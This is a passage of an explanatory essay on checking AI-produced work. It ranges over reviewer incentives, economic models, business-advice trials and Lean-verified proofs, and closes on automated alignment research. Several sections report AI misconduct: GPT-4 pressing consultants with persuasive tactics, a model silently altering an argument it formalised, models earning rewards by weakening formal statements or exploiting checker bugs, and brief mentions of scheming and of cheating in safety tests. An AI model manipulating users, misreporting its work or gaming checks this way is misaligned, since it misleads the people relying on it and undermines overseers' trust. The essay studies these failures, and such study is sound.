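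The paper also proves that more complicated pay rules can't fully avoid the problem if they depend only on which outputs were correct. The payment must grow without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. That logarithm triples when errors fall from one in ten to one in a thousand.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows that one output in a thousand is wrong could offer a bonus for a batch of 1,000 with no errors. A reviewer who checked nothing would still have a 37% chance of getting it. Checking everything would cost $1,000 of effort and make the bonus certain, so a bonus of about $1,600, or $1.60 per output, would be enough to make checking worthwhile. In practice, though, a careful reviewer who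 missed one error would lose the whole bonus. The employer would also need a cheap way to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, which would make the reviewer unnecessary.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors at a fixed rate, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails. They tried this on real survey and protein data, but they assumed how workers would respond to the pay, so they haven't shown that people would respond that way.

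Wharton lists other responses. A firm may delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people attentive. It may also do better with an AI whose weaknesses are predictable, because reviewers can then concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail. For example, a coding agent that made mistakes only in database code would be fairly easy to supervise.

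### When less checking does harm

Checking less can be the right decision. Suppose an error that gets through costs $500. When one output in ten is wrong, a $1 check saves $50 on average. When one in a thousand is wrong, the same check saves only 50 cents, so it is no longer worth doing. Fewer errors would still get through than before. With one output in ten wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors misses 2 per 100 outputs. If the rate falls to one in a thousand and nobody checks, an average of 0.1 errors per 100 outputs get through.

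People judge an AI's error rate mainly by the errors they notice, so they can underestimate it. If one output in ten is wrong and the reviewer notices only a tenth of those errors, the AI will seem to be wrong one time in a hundred. The reviewer may then check less and notice even fewer errors. This would happen whether the model had become more accurate or only more persuasive, but checking less is justified only if the model is more accurate.

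Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker with limited time who must choose between putting more effort into each project and completing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves their combined results. A worker who underestimates the AI spends too long on each project and benefits more slowly. A worker who overestimates it puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of AI ability the combined results get worse as the AI improves.

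Qi and Wang don't estimate how often workplaces fall in that range, so their result shows only that the loss is possible. The evidence for the misjudgement itself is better. In METR's early trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The opposite error is also common, as Moehring's radiologists showed, and some firms probably lose more when people ignore a good AI than when they trust a bad one.

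### An economy that can't check its own output

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The paper gives each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail. In the model, the investment costs far more to verify, even if the expert spends only a few hours on it, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known.

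Firms automate a task if an AI can do it for less than a person's wage. They can afford to verify the work if doing so fits their verification budget. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks. People can afford to verify six, and AI can cheaply do four of those six. The gap, which is the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can verify, is minus 20%, and people can verify all the automated work. Computing then gets cheaper until AI can do nine tasks, including all six that people can verify. The gap is now 30%, and firms can automate three tasks that they can't afford to check.

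People may also become able to verify fewer tasks. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain expertise by doing routine work and gradually lose it when they don't. In the simplest version of their model, halving the time people spend on routine work eventually halves their expertise and doubles the cost of verification, unless they practise in some other way or wages change. When experts correct an AI, they also leave records that companies can use to automate more of the experts' work.

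A firm can profit from using work it hasn't verified because other people bear part of the damage. For example, an AI analysis might save a firm $1,000 in wages, while a full check would cost $600. Without the check, errors would do $900 of damage on average, $300 to the firm and $600 to its customers. The firm would gain $700 if it skipped the check and $400 if it paid for it. Counting the customers' losses, the total gain would be $100 without the check and $400 with it. If the firm were liable for all the damage, it would choose to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend stronger liability for this reason, though customers can claim compensation only if they discover the damage and trace it to the analysis.

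The same incentives could make output rise while usefulness falls. Suppose a consultancy used to sell 100 reports a year, of which 90 were useful. With AI it sells 300, of which 80 are useful. Its clients are worse off, but its accounts show only that sales have tripled. Catalini and colleagues call the output that isn't useful "counterfeit utility" and warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which it is widespread. They expect the harm to appear suddenly, once enough hidden faults cause failures at the same time.

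This conclusion comes partly from the model's definitions. Its production equation counts an AI's work as productive only if people can affordably verify it, so correct work that nobody can afford to check adds nothing. That seems too strict. A correct program runs whether or not anyone has read it, and the 80 useful reports would help clients who never checked them. Catalini and colleagues also argue that measured output would boom on unverified work, but the equation makes it hard to see why. They make that argument in words and with historical examples, such as Zillow's algorithmic house-buying business, which overpaid for homes before it collapsed in 2021.

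They don't estimate the model's main quantities from data, but they cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This supports the first step of the argument about expertise, that AI reduces the supply of junior work. It will take years to find out whether a shortage of competent checkers follows. They also haven't measured how much riskier it is to have one AI check another. They assume that the two share many blind spots, which is plausible when both have similar training, and Greenblatt's credulous reviewers are consistent with it. But a separate test suite or a different kind of model might share far fewer.

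The basic mechanism doesn't depend on these stronger assumptions. If the cost of generating work falls much faster than the cost of checking it, and firms don't pay for all the damage their errors cause, some firms will use work without checking it even when it would have been worth checking. How many firms do this has to be measured.

### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies are well placed to make that measurement because they use coding agents heavily and have many experts, but most of the figures they publish describe how much they use AI.

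Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers presumably approved much of that code, but the percentage measures adoption, not correctness. Anthropic also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers read all of it in the time they spent reading their own code in 2024, each line would get about a forty-fifth as much attention. They also have tests and AI reviewers, so less reading doesn't have to mean more errors, but the company is clearly not relying on people to read every line.

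In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure also measures adoption rather than the quality of the work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, so the figure would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code includes an internal figure that comes closer to measuring correctness. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled by its own judgment, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have checked less because the work had improved. But if Claude counted convincing failures as successes, its success rate could rise without the work improving, and people convinced by the same failures would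 also intervene less. It would help to have engineers who hadn't worked on these sessions judge a sample of them.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Whether these rates measure correctness depends on how someone decided a task was complete. If a researcher looked at the result and accepted it, the 46% is an approval rate and includes any errors the researcher missed. The low score for serving code is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the person or system judging the work did not simply approve it.

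Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90% because the two companies counted different things, and an AI can write nearly all the code in a change that a person has steered. The 88% is the company's own measure of human involvement, and it doesn't distinguish an engineer who found a serious fault from one who reworded the instructions. A fall to 50% could mean either that the code had improved or that the engineers had stopped checking it.

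## Business advice whose results arrive late

Strategic advice, like the advice about the second warehouse, can take years to show results, and other factors may have caused those results. Researchers can account for these factors by giving an AI adviser to some businesses at random and comparing their results with those of the rest.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial, run in 2023 with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers gave 322 owners free use of a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got a standard business training guide. Everyone reported revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in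 the two months after it began.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare businesses that were below the median before the trial with those above it, and the two groups fared differently.

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on revenue and profits | −8% | +15% |
| Median number of messages to the assistant | 9 | 8.5 |
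| Owners reporting discounts or advertising, without and with the assistant | 39%, 51% | 52%, 51% |
| Owners with the assistant who mentioned it when describing changes | 2.5% | 11% |

The gain for stronger businesses is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker ones.

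Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner. Otis and colleagues think the difference came from which suggestions owners followed. Stronger owners described changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. Weaker owners more often cut prices or paid for advertising. This explanation is incomplete and came from a later, exploratory analysis. Stronger owners mentioned discounts and advertising just as often, so these can't be bad ideas for every business.

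The loss is also less certain than the headline suggests, because owners reported their own figures and the loss is no longer statistically significant on a scale that measures roughly proportional changes. Otis and colleagues reject that scale because businesses reporting zero distort it. And two months is a short time to judge advertising, since the owner pays for it immediately and new customers may come later.

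None of the signs of approval would have revealed the harm. In surveys, owners rated the quality and relevance of the business advice they had received in the past month. Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that the assistant had no consistent effect on these ratings, either on average or among weaker or stronger owners separately. The questions covered advice from all sources, so they don't show how owners would have rated the assistant alone. Weaker owners used the assistant as much as stronger ones did. Both groups seldom mentioned it when they described changes to their business, so weaker owners' failure to mention it would not have revealed the harm either.

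Owners wouldn't have seen the harm in their accounts either. Average monthly profit among owners without the assistant rose from about 20,100 to 25,700 Kenyan shillings during the study. An owner whose profit was 8% lower than it would have been without the assistant could easily have seen it grow, and might have credited the assistant for the growth.

### Consultants with a misleading spreadsheet

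The Kenyan trial measured results but couldn't establish which pieces of advice were wrong. An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) could identify wrong answers because it used a problem with a known answer, but the company in the problem was invented, so there were no business results to measure. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also ran the recruiter experiment, and colleagues first released the study in 2023 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

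In one half of the experiment, 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested the task to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

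| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for clarity and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Most consultants could solve the problem, and many of those given GPT-4 would probably have solved it without the model. The scores came from other BCG consultants and business students, who didn't know the right answer.

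Wrong recommendations also scored higher when their writers had used AI. After adjusting for differences between the consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated the increase at 1.4 to 1.8 points, from 5.3 without AI. A wrong recommendation written with AI would score about 7, compared with 6 for a correct one written without it. The estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the answer wrong.

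The graders were judging the writing, so they weren't mistaken when they gave a clear but wrong memo a high score, and the experiment provides no false positive rate. But a chief executive who couldn't do the analysis would have little besides the writing to judge by. Among consultants without AI, correct memos scored about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones, so good writing was a weak sign of good analysis. AI raised the scores by more than that, whether or not the answer was right.

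The AI results were much better in the other half of the experiment, where consultants developed a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks. Those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and scored more than 30% higher. Graders trained in shoe design also preferred the AI-assisted work, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as evidence that AI doesn't systematically fool graders. That inference is reasonable for the originality of an idea or the quality of a press release. But nobody made the shoes, so the scores can't show whether the business plans would have worked.

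The researchers chose a single problem because a 2023 model would get it wrong, so the fall in correctness doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants today. The effect on the writing scores may last longer, because newer models presumably still write clearly when they are wrong.

### Challenging the model's answer

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a follow-up on 72 of the consultants, all of whom had questioned GPT-4's answer or asked it for justification. GPT-4 usually responded by arguing harder for its original recommendation, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". At first it added statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant's assessment and gave assurances about its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport.

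The researchers classified GPT-4's replies but didn't vary them at random, so the follow-up can't establish how many consultants would have found the right answer if the replies had been more neutral. According to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, the wider group of everyone who had GPT-4 for the brand problem numbered 244.

The 2026 models that gave in when simulated users insisted on a wrong fact about traffic lights behaved in nearly the opposite way to the consultants' model. The consultants, unlike those users, were often asking for reasons, but a model is a poor guide if it holds firm when wrong or gives way when right. The consultants would have learned more by going back to the interview notes.

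### Newer trials

Forecasts are a convenient form of business advice to study because they can be checked on a known date. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had about 300 managers and executives predict the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant first saw a chart of recent prices and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half talked to each other.

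The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were worse than their old ones. Those who discussed their forecasts in groups became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. An executive's confidence after using ChatGPT would have been a misleading measure of how much it had helped. However, everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price, so a sharp rise could have made the optimists look right. The experiment would be more convincing with 50 unrelated companies.

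Other recent studies measure either opinions or results. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who didn't. The study included only 52 students, and nobody tested the plans in a market. An older experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), found that plans rewritten by GPT-3.5 attracted at least as much interest from evaluators as the entrepreneurs' originals.

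*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) gave sellers in a laboratory market a chatbot adviser. By the end, 74% of those who had only the chatbot had consulted it, but the chatbot had no significant effect on prices. Buteau summarises a trial with 515 startups in which guidance on where to use AI nearly doubled revenue, though this trial tested advice about AI rather than advice given by AI.

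No published trial of a current model appears to have measured both how much business owners liked its advice and how the advice affected their profits. Two trials in progress may provide better evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is following entrepreneurs in Kampala, half of whom have an AI mentor. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) has a final survey planned for 2027 that will cover sales and profits, though the models that the firms started with will be old by then.

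### How many decisions it takes to compare two advisers

A company could try to do its own test. Suppose the chain of shops makes large decisions with two AI advisers, and 50% turn out well with one and 45% with the other. That is one extra failure in every 20 decisions, which could easily cost more than the software. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of decisions needed for each adviser is then

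(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much results vary by luck. The last term is the square of the gap between the two success rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

The chain might make ten decisions of this size in a busy year, so if it split them evenly between the advisers, the test would take more than three centuries.

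| Success rates | Decisions needed for each adviser | Years at ten decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 312 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 77 |
| 50% and 30% | 90 | 18 |
| 50% and 20% | 36 | 7 |

A company could therefore notice a disastrous adviser within a decade, but not a slightly worse one. Stopping the comparison early wouldn't help much, because after 100 decisions with each adviser, the worse one would still have about a 22% chance of being ahead.

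These figures are also correct only if the company can tell whether each decision succeeded. Suppose managers misjudge one result in five, because a recession makes a good plan fail or a boom makes a bad one succeed. The success rates would then appear to be 50% and 47%, and the company would need about 4,350 decisions for each adviser. If each result also took three years, the vendor would probably have replaced both models before the company could judge its first decision.

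The chain could learn faster by scoring narrower forecasts. The warehouse analysis must have predicted transport costs, and the chain could compare that prediction with its bills every month. If the analysis had counted some savings twice, actual savings would soon fall short of the forecast, and the chain could fairly easily allow for changes in fuel prices. But accurate cost forecasts wouldn't prove that the warehouse was a good idea, since the chain would never learn how it would have done without one.

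### Pooling results across firms

If 312 firms each contributed ten decisions a year, one year of decisions would be enough for the 50% and 45% comparison once the results arrived. AI vendors have far more business customers than that, but a vendor usually sees the questions and ratings without the results. Each firm knows only its own results and has good reasons to keep its strategy secret.

Firms would also need to agree on what counts as success and record which advice they followed. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead. A new model could look better than it is if well-run firms adopted it first, or worse if firms saved it for their hardest problems. Assigning models at random would solve this, but few boards would accept a randomly assigned model for advice on an acquisition. Firms also affect each other. A price cut that works for one shop may fail if the same model recommends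 it to every shop on the street.

Pooling is possible when one organisation already holds the records. *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (Kaplan and Raimondi, 2026) studies human advisers using a Northern California network's records of all its dealings with firms from 2006 to 2023. It uses differences in how close firms were to an advice centre, rather than comparing firms that sought advice with firms that didn't. A similar study of AI would need another source of chance differences in access, because distance doesn't affect who can use a chatbot.

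A pooled average could still hide harm to some firms, as it did in Kenya. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the Kenyan trial's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, recommends checking separately whether different kinds of users make better decisions. Each group would then need its own large sample.

### Human advisers are rarely scored either

Companies have bought strategic advice for decades without knowing their consultants' success rates. A human consultant can also write a persuasive memo that is wrong, and the client has just as few decisions to judge the advice by and waits just as long for the results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues based their rubric for clarity and persuasiveness on how workplaces evaluate such work. It would be unfair to reject AI advice for lacking a record that human advisers also lack. The AI may also be the only adviser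 a small business can afford. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant, according to Columbia Business School.

A single AI model can give the same bad advice to many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 5% chance of receiving a certain piece of bad advice. If they use separate advisers who make mistakes independently, about 50 firms will get it, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If they all use one model that has a 5% chance of having the flaw, usually none will get it, but one time in 20 all of them will. The average is 50 firms either way, but the shared model could damage a whole industry. Real cases fall in between, because human consultants follow the same fashions and a model adapts its advice to what each firm tells it.

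Using different models may not spread the risk much. Fortune (2026) reports on a study led by Esade Business School in which various models tended to give fashionable answers to workplace problems, even when other answers fit the situation better. The researchers call this "trendslop".

A model is easier to test than a consultancy. Researchers can give it the same case a hundred times, change one detail, or hide the decisive fact in the interview notes to see whether the model finds it. A vendor that discovers a flaw can correct it for every customer. Researchers could also test each of two models on 1,560 past business decisions without waiting for new results. But they would know only the outcome of the option each company chose, and the models might already have read about that outcome.

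## Mathematics, where superhuman work can be checked

People can safely rely on a proof they don't understand if a computer has checked every step. This makes mathematics the main exception to the problem of convincing but wrong work, but the problem still occurred there in 2025. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five unproved conjectures from their own field, a branch of optimisation, with one or two background papers for each. The model produced nearly correct proofs for three, and in one of these it refuted the researchers' conjecture and proved a different result. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing at first, and the researchers found deep flaws only when they checked the details. This checking took so long that they tested only one model on five problems.

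In 2026 AI companies began to publish major results together with proofs that a computer can check.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement in code. A person or an AI then supplies a proof term, which is code that builds the proof out of smaller proofs. A small program called the kernel works out what the term proves and compares this with the formal statement.

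For example, a proof of "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" works as a function. It takes a proof that some number is divisible by 4 and returns a proof that the number is even, so it can turn a proof that 12 is divisible by 4 into a proof that 12 is even. If someone gives it a proof that 12 is divisible by 3 instead, the kernel rejects the term, even though 12 is even. Every theorem the proof cites must pass the same check, back to Lean's three standard axioms.

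Lean's kernel checks only the proof term, so a confident explanation or a famous author has no effect on the result, and neither does the way the proof was found. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including AI-written code, as "untrusted search". Even if an AI guesses wildly for a week before it produces a term that passes, the theorem is as secure as any other in Lean.

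The kernel can itself have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that a bug let the kernel accept an invalid proof in July 2026, and that the developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. The usual protection is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people, because an invalid proof would then pass only if it triggered a bug in each one. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision.

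### The results of 2026

Formal proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

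In September, OpenAI settled the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's system proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens of text, which would take one person centuries to read, but because the proof was checked in Lean, nobody needs to read that text to know that the theorem is true.

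Anyone with a large enough computer can run the proof, so no one needs to trust OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning of his work on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is over credit and does not affect whether the proof can be checked.

In December, Anthropic published Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. An operator is a rule that moves the points of the space in a regular way. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace. In 2023, two mathematicians had separately posted papers claiming that such a subspace always exists.

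*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows what an outside check involves. The auditors rebuilt the 3,753 lines of Lean on their own machine and ran the proof through three kernels. They traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition to make sure the statement described the intended kind of space. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and confirmed that the proof then failed.

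Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published articles were trivial, such as misprints and wrong table entries, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a proof published in 1986 relied on a claim that fails for one particular group, and that Axiom proved a new theorem to close the gap.

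The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, so the results that depend on it still hold. But the faulty argument had remained for 40 years in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics. Human reviewers can also accept incorrect work, even when they are experts with decades to check it.

The most extreme case is Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long, that it has passed six checkers, and that nobody can explain why it works.

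### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

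The formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Its negation takes one line to prove, and every kernel would accept the proof. A careless author could then announce a computer-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the theorem covers only positive integers. Adding the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than zero repairs the statement.

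A competent Lean user would spot this mistake at once. Misleading definitions are harder to find because they may be far from the statement that uses them. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files to demonstrate ways of cheating. Three of them changed the meaning of familiar terms and passed every kernel, so only someone who read the definitions could tell that anything was wrong.

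The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and it calls the existence of Axiom's proof the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable for a definition that wrongly leaves a group off the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make that claim easier to prove.

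Sometimes the formal statement is fine but isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume that it did.

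Even when the theorem in Lean matches the original statement, the Lean proof may not match the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without noting the change, and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code passed would have thought the original argument was sound.

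They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives where the Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong, and the theorem is true either way. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper and use it elsewhere.

No checker can determine whether a result is worth having. OpenAI's theorem allows an outside force on the fluid, and some mathematicians may care more about the case without one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understands would establish that the hypothesis is true, but it may teach people less about prime numbers than a readable proof would.

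Even so, people have far less to check than before. To rely on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, they have to understand a short statement, while the kernel checks the 13 million lines. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the proof proves exactly that statement. The manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, and this procedure is meant to be safe even if they are.

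### What training on checked proofs rewards

Suppose a model attempts a hard theorem 1,000 times, each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of being correct, and a hurried mathematician accepts 5% of the wrong proofs. On average, two proofs will be correct, and the mathematician will accept about 50 wrong ones. If a developer rewards every accepted proof, about 96% of the rewards will go to wrong proofs, and the model will learn whatever made them convincing. If the developer uses the kernel instead, only the two correct proofs will earn rewards.

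In the approval formula, *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*, the kernel keeps the false positive rate *f* at zero, so the model can raise approval only by being right more often. Extra attempts, which weren't safe with Greenblatt's AI reviewers, are safe here because they raise the chance of finding a correct proof and the kernel still rejects every wrong one.

These benefits depend on the developer fixing the statement in advance. If the model also writes the statement, it can earn the reward by making the theorem easier. For instance, Fermat's Last Theorem applies when *n* is at least 3. The model could add the condition that *n* is less than 3 to the formal version. No number meets both conditions, so there would be nothing left to prove. A model might do this without intending to cheat, and training would reinforce it.

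Training could also reward a model for exploiting a bug in the kernel. Breitner, who supervised the work on Lean's verified kernel, has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). That is encouraging, but agents have had little reason to try while writing real proofs has worked so well.

### From proofs to strategy

Lean can also check claims about software. In early 2026, an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). This is much stronger evidence than passing tests, which try only some inputs, so they can miss bugs. But the proof is only as good as the specification, the formal description of what the program should do. For example, if the specification for a compression program requires only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a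 program that leaves every file unchanged will satisfy it. Requiring the output to be smaller doesn't work either, because no program can shrink every possible file without losing information.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. People can say fairly exactly what such software should do. Most business software has no description that exact, and some of the faults METR's maintainers objected to, such as verbose code, would be hard to rule out in one.

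People can often check an attack on a cipher by running it and testing whether the key it recovers opens the message. Attacks on full-strength ciphers may take too long to run, so researchers instead prove how the number of steps grows with key length. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns against reading too much into such proofs. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of *n* bits and a new one takes 10¹² × 2^(0.9*n*). The new attack is faster for keys longer than about 400 bits, and Lean could verify that. But against a 256-bit key, the new attack would be about 20,000 times slower.

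In empirical science, experiments can show that an idea is wrong, but they are slow. If an AI proposes 1,000 battery materials and a laboratory can test ten a week, the tests will take almost two years. Someone has to decide which to test first, probably by how promising each proposal looks, so a persuasive proposal can get tested sooner, although its persuasiveness can't change the result. A developer who wanted to train on these results would get only ten a week, some of them distorted by experimental error, whereas a kernel can check proofs continuously.

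Nobody can write the specification for strategy, because it would have to define a good decision for this company, including how much risk its owners should accept and what competitors will do. Some AI safety researchers call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A model's record in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it does these tasks, because the kernel that checked its proofs cannot check its advice.

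Part of a strategy paper can still be checked. The chain of shops could require the warehouse analysis to list every saving once and calculate the total from that list. A program could then detect a saving entered twice under the same name. It would miss one entered as "fewer van journeys" on page 3 and again as "lower fuel costs" on page 9, unless someone who understood the business had specified that the two overlapped.

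## Using AI to judge whether the next AI is safe

Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release requires weighing incomplete evidence about the future, and no program can check the conclusion. AI companies already use models for parts of this work and want to hand over more, because alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) has more promising ideas than people to pursue them. But if a model's safety research is convincing but wrong, a developer could release a dangerous successor believing it was safe.

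Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could happen even if no model is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that a model that makes mistakes and oversells its work would be enough to cause it. All four researchers work at UK AISI, the British institute that reported on models cheating in its cybersecurity tests.

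### The plan

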